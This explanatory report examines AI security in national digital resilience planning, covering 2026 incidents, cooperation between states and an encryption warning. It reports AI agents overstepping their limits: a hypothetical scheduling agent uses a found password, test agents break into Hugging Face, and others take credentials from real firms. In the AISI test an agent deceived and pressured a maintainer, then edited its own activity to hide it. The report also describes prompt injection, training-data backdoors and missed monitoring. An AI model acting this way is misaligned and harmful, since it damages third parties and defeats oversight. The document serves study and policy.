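# AI security in national digital resilience planning, and the role of international AI safety networks

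## What do AI security, AI safety and digital resilience mean?

Digital resilience is the ability of a society's digital services to withstand a failure or attack, keep essential functions running, recover and adapt. Governments plan for it because hospitals, banks, power grids and tax offices now depend on computer systems that sometimes fail and that criminals and hostile states sometimes break into. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this planning because operators of vital services buy AI systems, attackers and defenders both use them, and the systems can do damage without an attacker. Work on these problems is called AI security or AI safety, and governments use the two terms inconsistently.

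### Digital resilience and cybersecurity

Cybersecurity usually means keeping intruders away from computers and data and catching those who get in. Resilience planners expect this to fail sometimes. The fullest engineering account of resilience is *SP 800-160, Vol. 2, Rev. 1*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions, and applies the term to anything from a single component to a whole nation.

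That definition assumes that no defence keeps out a skilled attacker every time, and that an attacker who gets in may stay. NIST warns that an intruder can go unnoticed for months or years, or even forever. Many resilience techniques therefore work whether or not anyone has detected a problem. Engineers keep spare systems, mix different kinds of equipment so that one flaw does not bring down everything, and divide networks into sections so that damage in one does not spread. They also accept that a system may have to run in a degraded state for a while, and that its owners may sacrifice less important parts to save the essential ones. NIST compares this to the human body, which fights off most infections and recovers from others, though not always fully.

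If an intruder takes down a hospital's booking system, a cybersecurity team wants to know how the intruder got in and how to block that route. A resilience planner needs to find out whether surgeons can operate the next morning, which list they would work from, and how many days the hospital can keep running without the system.

Security and resilience are not sharply distinct. Chatham House, the British think tank, calls their objectives only "subtly different", with security aimed at avoiding failure and responding to it, and resilience at keeping the whole system functioning whatever happens. Some governments treat one as part of the other. According to Computer Weekly, the Dutch cyber security strategy counts preventing incidents as part of digital resilience, along with detecting them, limiting the damage and making recovery easier.

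### What a national resilience plan contains

National digital resilience plans differ in name and legal force, but they usually have much the same parts. Most of these parts appear in the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), the main cybersecurity law for its member states.

A plan begins with a list of essential operators, the organisations whose failure would disrupt a vital service such as power, health care, banking or telecoms. EU states had until 17 April 2025 to draw up their lists, and must review them at least every two years. Listed organisations give the authorities their contact details and the internet addresses of their machines, so that the authorities know whom to call and what to monitor. Organisations are usually listed because of their size, but a small firm is also included if it is the only provider of a vital service in its country, or if its failure could seriously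 affect public safety or health.

Operators on the list must manage their cyber risks to a minimum standard and report significant incidents. The directive defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on it. The definition does not require an attacker, so a botched software update can qualify. The European Union also defines a near miss as an event that could have done such harm but did not, and a large-scale incident as one that overwhelms a single state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two states.

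A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives the reports, works out what is happening and helps the victim contain it. Every EU state must have at least one, covering all the listed sectors, according to the legal text reproduced in *Coordinated Cybersecurity frameworks* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Hannes Snellman also records that a government's overarching national strategy must provide for identifying important assets, assess the risks to them, set out measures for preparedness, response and recovery, and list the authorities involved.

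The remaining elements are exercises, in which officials and operators rehearse a crisis, and fallback services, such as a backup site, a second supplier or paper forms, which take over when the main system stops. Both are easier to plan than to carry out, and nobody knows whether a fallback works until it has been tried. On the NL Digital Government site, the Dutch government promises joint exercises, quick recovery and less dependence on a small number of suppliers. But when the Netherlands set up a network to deal with long computer outages, there were plenty of designs, while implementation and testing were often missing, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands establishes cyber resilience network to strengthen public private digital defence* (2025).

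### Models, agents and the bodies that test them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it even if someone discovers a dangerous flaw.

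An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can send the email itself, read the reply, and change the calendar to match. An agent may also retain information between tasks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, it might check whether a model can find security holes in software, or whether an agent stays within the permissions its operator gave it.

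Companies evaluate their own models, and some governments evaluate them too. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI and advises government, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. Several others followed, and since 2024 the institutes have worked together in an international network (the Network).

Changes in official names can cause confusion. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the executive order behind the last change, which requires US agencies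 to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. An American document about "SI agents" is therefore about AI agents, and the term doesn't imply that they are more intelligent than people.

### AI security and AI safety

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting other systems from attacks made with AI. Much of it is familiar cybersecurity, since AI systems run on ordinary servers protected by ordinary passwords. But AI also has new vulnerabilities, which *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes to models learning from data, behaving probabilistically and, as agents, acting with more autonomy. Attackers can alter a model without touching the company's computers if they can slip material into its training data. They can also hide instructions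 in a document that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The evidence on several of these attacks remains uneven, according to the essay.

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intended. A model that confidently gives a nurse the wrong dose is a safety problem even if the system is secure against attack.

AI security and AI safety overlap because security classifies events by their cause and safety by their result. In older engineering usage, one definition in NIST's glossary describes security as protection against intentional subversion or forced failure, while safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. An attack that injures patients therefore falls under both. So does work to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, because it guards against a malicious person by fixing the model's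 own behaviour.

They can also conflict. NIST accepts that secure operation may be directly at odds with safe operation, and that a system may have to run briefly in an unsafe or insecure state to keep an essential function going. For example, disconnecting a hospital's scheduling software at the first sign of intrusion protects the records, but may leave operating theatre staff without the list of patients due for surgery.

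Politics has blurred the terms further. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". This was mostly true, but the announcement also gave it a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

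The renamed institute still dealt with a good deal of AI safety, by the minister's own account. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better fitted priorities the team had always had. Kyle also cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and called the institute critical to dealing with this. Harm that a model causes without a malicious user is plainly an AI safety concern. So in British usage "AI security" can cover the whole study of severe AI risks, and readers have to check what a body tests before drawing conclusions from its name.

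### Target, tool and source

Incident planners benefit more from asking whether the AI was the target of an attack, a tool used by an attacker or a defender, or the source of the harm.

US officials have been working towards a similar division. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories. In "AI under attack", someone compromises the AI system, for instance by prompt injection, corrupting its training data or stealing the model. In "misuse or malfunction", the AI causes harm although its security is intact. The second category includes both a state using a commercial model to run hacking operations and an AI system failing by itself inside critical infrastructure. These cases are worth separating because only misuse has a culprit who can be blocked or prosecuted.

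*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a colleague's talk at the same workshop, adds that AI can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to write more persuasive fraudulent emails or run whole attack campaigns, while defenders can use it to watch a network for intruders or as a decoy to lure them. NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity covers both uses, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It discusses using AI to detect threats and automate responses, and using better staff training and automated defences to counter attackers who use AI.

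Suppose the hospital has bought an AI agent from a foreign provider to schedule operations. The agent reads referral letters, checks staff rosters and theatre availability, writes the daily operating list and notifies patients.

In one case, somebody tampers with the agent, so the AI is the target. A referral letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward patient files to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The hospital can respond much as it would to any other breach, by cutting the connection, keeping the evidence and calling the CSIRT. But deleting the letter may not end the problem, because an instruction saved in the agent's memory can affect later tasks. If the tampering happened in the provider's training data, the hospital might find nothing wrong on its own machines.

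In another case, the scheduling agent works perfectly, but an outsider uses a different AI model to write a convincing message to a clerk, obtains a password and locks up the patient records. Here AI is the attacker's tool, and the hospital could suffer the same attack even if it had never bought any AI. It would respond much as it would to an attack made without AI, though it may have to act faster. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may move too fast for human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The company behind the attacker's model may be able to close the attacker's account, but an attacker using an open-weight model may not have one.

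Now suppose there is no attack. The manager tells the agent to shorten the wait for hip operations. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, uses it to enter the intensive care roster, which it has no permission to change, and moves nurses to the orthopaedic theatres. Here the AI itself is the source of the harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies now call this kind of event a control incident, and that they exclude the tampering case because they count an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text as instructed. Loss of control is at the extreme end of the same scale, and is far more severe than the roster change. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous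 general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic.

Ordinary incident response is least suited to this last case, because there is no intruder to expel, and changing the password closes one route without explaining why the agent took it. *AI-IRS*, from Japan's AI safety institute, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", as resilience planning does, and argues that existing frameworks do not adequately handle an AI system whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. Responders who cannot tell how far the damage reaches may shut down much more than necessary. The institute therefore wants operators to judge AI systems by whether staff can see what a system is doing and contain it.

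In all three cases, the hospital needs a recent operating list on the first morning, stored where neither the agent nor an intruder could have altered it, and staff who know how to work from it. Finding the cause comes later and can be hard, because an agent that opens files it shouldn't looks much the same whether or not a hidden instruction prompted it. To tell the difference, investigators need the record of everything the agent read before it acted, which may be on the provider's servers in another country.

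## What have advanced AI systems done to real networks so far?

People have used AI systems to break into real organisations, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several more that nobody had asked them to attack. When agents went beyond their instructions during tests, the companies and the government institute running the tests had detailed logs and published long accounts. Spies and thieves publish nothing, so AI-assisted crime, which is probably far more common, is much harder to describe.

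### Deliberate misuse

The best-known misuse case of 2025 is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disrupted and described that November. In *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, Qasim (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of a global hacking operation. They targeted government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them. These details come from Anthropic, which could report them because the attackers used a model that the company could monitor and cut off.

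### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure, the machines behind its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know whose model powered the agents, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

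OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models to measure the full extent of their abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and offline, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI.

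Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. Many of them were stuck. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Accounts differ slightly on the agents' aim. OpenAI says that a main driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they got them. The scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, while others noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

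Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

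The known harm was small compared with that access. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the damage to anyone who ran them. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, used someone's account at an unnamed storage provider, and on 19 July gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Schneier remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

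Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the compromise. Its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready.

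OpenAI had missed several chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, the company found that an internal software service had been thoroughly compromised, cleaned it up, and resumed testing two days later. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a seemingly unrelated alert about OpenAI's internal systems led it to discover its connection to the breach the next day. OpenAI has since found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running such monitors on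 these tests.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's live systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

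All six were hacking exercises with a fictional target. Claude's prompt described its setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact it found. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 infected systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.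 In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application.

Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and Anthropic itself took roughly three months to notice the earliest case.

It is debatable whether these count as control incidents, since Claude had instructions to attack and the prompt set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. That description fits much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, and it continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real,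 but then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, though it admits that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### AISI's own incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, staff at AISI, the British institute, saw data leaving one of their test systems through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they traced it to an AI agent, and they stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards.

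AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in all. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and, unlike Anthropic, gave the agents internet access on purpose. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The one-in-five rate should be treated with caution because the nine runs were not independent. Agents left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

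In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

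The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the change and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only inside an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI accepts some of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope, and the instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say when or to what extent the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. It has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

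### How fast AI hacking skills are growing

AISI also measures how quickly models are getting better at this kind of work. It tests them on self-contained hacking exercises, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on expert estimates of how long the rest would take. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

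In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which means nearly a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. The estimate covers few models, but leaving out any single one from before Mythos Preview moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

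The exercises have become too easy to measure the best models well. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). The cap keeps results comparable but lowers scores. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. These figures also predate AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

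AISI builds cyber ranges to test models on tasks closer to a real attack on a company than short exercises are. These are small simulated corporate networks that a model must work through from end to end. Mythos Preview completed one range, which involves a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other in 3 of 10. But the model starts with a foothold inside the network, and nobody is defending the network. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the model would perform against an organisation whose staff watch for intruders, but they should concern organisations without that monitoring.

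Open-weight models acquire these skills after a short delay. AISI found that V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What most attacks look like

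European organisations usually face much cruder attacks. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025 for its Threat Landscape 2026. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51.3% of them, and unauthorised access another 39.5%, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*. Public administration was the most frequent target, with 31.8% of incidents, and more than four-fifths of those were denial-of-service attacks.

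However, the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. Ideology motivated 57.3% of cyberattacks on EU entities in 2025, money 29.2% and espionage 6.3%, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE* (2026), and the ideological attacks had no large-scale impact. Organisations in critical sectors regard denial-of-service attacks as background noise and worry more about ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. One ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. None of the 2026 test incidents disrupted public services on anything near that scale.

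ENISA found that criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists used AI during 2025, "although often in a supporting role", as quoted in Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*. They used it to write phishing messages, research targets and develop malicious code, mostly to do familiar tasks faster. ENISA's assessment of 2025 and 2026 also mentions automated searches for software vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog*. The agency expects AI to take on more stages of an attack. AI applications have become targets too, according to Help Net Security, because they may connect to sensitive files and credentials, and a compromised one could give an attacker a route into trusted systems.

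The 2025 figures may well understate the situation in 2026, because they stop on 31 December, before the test incidents and the models that broke AISI's trend. ENISA also works mainly from open sources, and it could identify how the intruder got in for only 5.2% of unauthorised-access incidents, or roughly 170 cases. Investigators who don't know how an attacker got in will seldom know whether a model helped. Even Hugging Face, which has expertise in AI and had a full log of the attack, could not name the model, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know they had been attacked. ENISA's count would probably have missed many AI-driven intrusions if they were common in 2025, though this doesn't show that they were.

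The July incidents, on the other hand, probably overstate the risk from an AI agent in everyday use, such as a hospital's scheduling agent, which works under very different conditions. The developers and AISI had asked their agents to hack something, had turned off protections that customers normally get, and in many cases had set tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its test models did. Even without those safeguards, the six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500.

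These reassurances come mostly from the companies whose agents caused the incidents. They apply to the agents an organisation runs itself, and are less help against agents run by others. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the security company that lost its credentials had no part in Anthropic's. Developers test their strongest models before release, often with safeguards off, so an outsider can be exposed to a model it cannot yet buy. The safeguards around ChatGPT or Claude also do not restrain anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model without safeguards.

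## Can a single state manage these threats alone?

A state can do most of the work of digital resilience by itself, such as making hospitals keep backups, paying for spare systems and rehearsing for failures. But it has little say over the foreign software its hospitals run or the AI models that foreign companies build, and it may be among the last to learn what those models can do. For these reasons, many AI scientists, executives and officials argue that no state can manage the threats alone.

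### The argument from interdependence

States share software and suppliers. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an industry report in which 98% of codebases contain open-source components, which anyone may reuse. In critical-infrastructure industries, about 80% of codebases have a high- or critical-risk vulnerability. A flaw in one popular component can therefore expose a power company in Portugal and a bank in Japan on the same day. Training data can spread vulnerabilities in a similar way. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) in models of very different sizes. Developers in many countries might collect the same documents from the web.

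Cloud computing adds to the dependence. Miguel De Bruycker, head of Belgium's cybersecurity centre, told the Financial Times that keeping data entirely within Europe is currently impossible, according to Antena 3's *"Europa a pierdut internetul", avertizează un oficial belgian*. Still, not every shared supplier requires an international response. For example, the IT supplier hit by the ransomware attack that affected so many Swedish municipalities was subject to Swedish law.

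Frontier models come from very few countries, and their developers decide who gets early access. When Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to 12 named organisations and 30 unnamed ones. The following month, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), told members of parliament that no EU or national authority had tested the model. The BSI had to rely on its British and American counterparts, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The British case shows that a government can test a foreign model if the developer grants access, but building a domestic alternative is much harder. The European Commission puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, more than most states can afford.

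Open-weight models are hard for any single government to control because a ban in one country does not affect copies elsewhere. They also make states less dependent, since no foreign company or government can withdraw a model that a defender has already downloaded. Hugging Face's investigators needed one in July, when commercial models refused to help them. The supply of open models may not last, however. Plattner told the same meeting that several Chinese companies had stopped updating theirs, possibly because they were moving to closed development.

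Attackers can work from anywhere, and catching them usually takes help from another country's police. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimates that about 100 countries have acquired commercial spyware, according to Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*. Cross-border attacks were a problem long before AI, though, and a foreign attacker still needs a way in, which the victim has often left open. "Tech on the cheap" has exposed British organisations to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

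The remaining premise is that a state may not know what new AI models can do. A model's developer is usually the first to know, and the developer's home government is likely to be next. Domestic spending helps other states least with this problem, because they can't prepare for an ability they have never heard of.

Yoshua Bengio told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made a similar appeal in an open letter that August. They warned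 of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread. They asked governments to coordinate cyber defence locally, nationally and internationally, share intelligence and provide funding, though they named no sums, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The signatories, some of which sell AI-powered tools for cyber defence, also argued that defenders need such tools.

The best defence against a cross-border threat can still be local. A hospital, for example, can recover from a foreign ransomware attack using its own backups. The fact that a threat crosses borders therefore does not prove that a state cannot manage it alone. Asking how one country's efforts add to another's helps identify where a state needs others.

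### How efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. International public goods have these properties across borders. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the supply of a public good depends on how individual contributions combine. Scott Barrett applied this idea to problems between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

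Sometimes the outcome for a whole group depends on its weakest member. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, so the lowest wall determines whether the island floods. Barrett's example is smallpox, which could return to any country as long as it survived in one. A shared supplier can create the same problem if an intruder who breaks into one customer can use the supplier's connections to reach the rest.

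Suppose 100 operators are connected in this way, and each has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a break-in. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 100 stay secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though each operator looks safe by itself. For the whole group to have a 99% chance, each operator would need a chance of about 99.99%.

If one of the 100 operators is careless and has only a 50% chance of staying secure, the chance that all of them stay secure falls to about 18%. Raising the careless operator to 99% would double that chance, while making one of the careful operators perfectly secure would add only a fifth of a percentage point. A rich state may therefore gain more by paying for a poorer neighbour's security than by spending the same money at home.

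When operators all use the same software, their failures are unlikely to be independent. If 100 unconnected operators each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, one fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is below one in a million. If instead the only danger is a 1% annual chance of a fatal flaw in a product they all use, the average is still one failure a year, but all 100 fail together. A country can usually cope with losing one hospital's systems, but losing 100 at once is a national emergency. To reduce this risk, resilience planners divide networks and mix suppliers, which any government can require without a treaty.

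In other cases only the best single effort matters. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of anti-missile batteries around a city, where one accurate shot is enough, and Barrett's was deflecting an asteroid. Evaluating a frontier model is similar, because if one institute does first-rate work and finds a dangerous ability, ten mediocre tests add little beyond a check for mistakes. But unlike deflecting an asteroid, an evaluation protects only people who learn the result. Whoever owns the result can keep it secret, so it becomes a public good only when it is published.

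The benefit of patching software, like that of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each patched machine is one fewer that attackers can hold to ransom or use against others, and a few unpatched machines do not cancel the benefit. Free-riding, the usual problem with such goods, is less serious here than with emissions because the owner of a patched machine gets much of the benefit.

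### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and its security relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

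The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, while the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official would not yet name the companies. At least one other American company, the internet firm Cloudflare, knew more than the public. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but could not give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

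Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 3 December that British officials had heard about the encryption threat from their American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

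EU governments complained that they were not getting full information. Their officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts, according to Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian account of a Politico report. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, based its public advice on "available information" and could not say when a risk to current encryption methods might arise, according to Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. It is unclear from that wording how much the BSI had heard in private.

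The two companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The obvious reason is that a full description would help attackers. But outside cryptographers cannot check a result they haven't seen, and operators who don't know which algorithm is weak cannot tell which system to repair first. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, told Politico that the key information would probably arrive late and called this very problematic.

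Even so, every other state could start work from the public warning without knowing the flaw. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA advised owners of sensitive systems to inventory where they use cryptography, write the new standards into purchasing contracts, and plan to replace hardware that they cannot update. The NSA also advised them to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix at once.

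Deciding how fast to move is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. The NCSC still wants organisations to complete the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, and Britain's target for everything else is 2035. Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient but kept it under review, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. EU states had already agreed to finish moving critical infrastructure by the end of 2030, and the Commission announced no change, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. A company with modern systems can move faster than a national health service, so the gap does not prove the official dates wrong. But a government that has not seen the findings has little basis for choosing between 2027 and 2031.

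Delay also causes harm that later upgrades cannot undo. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it one day. Upgrading encryption protects future messages but not copies that have already been stolen.

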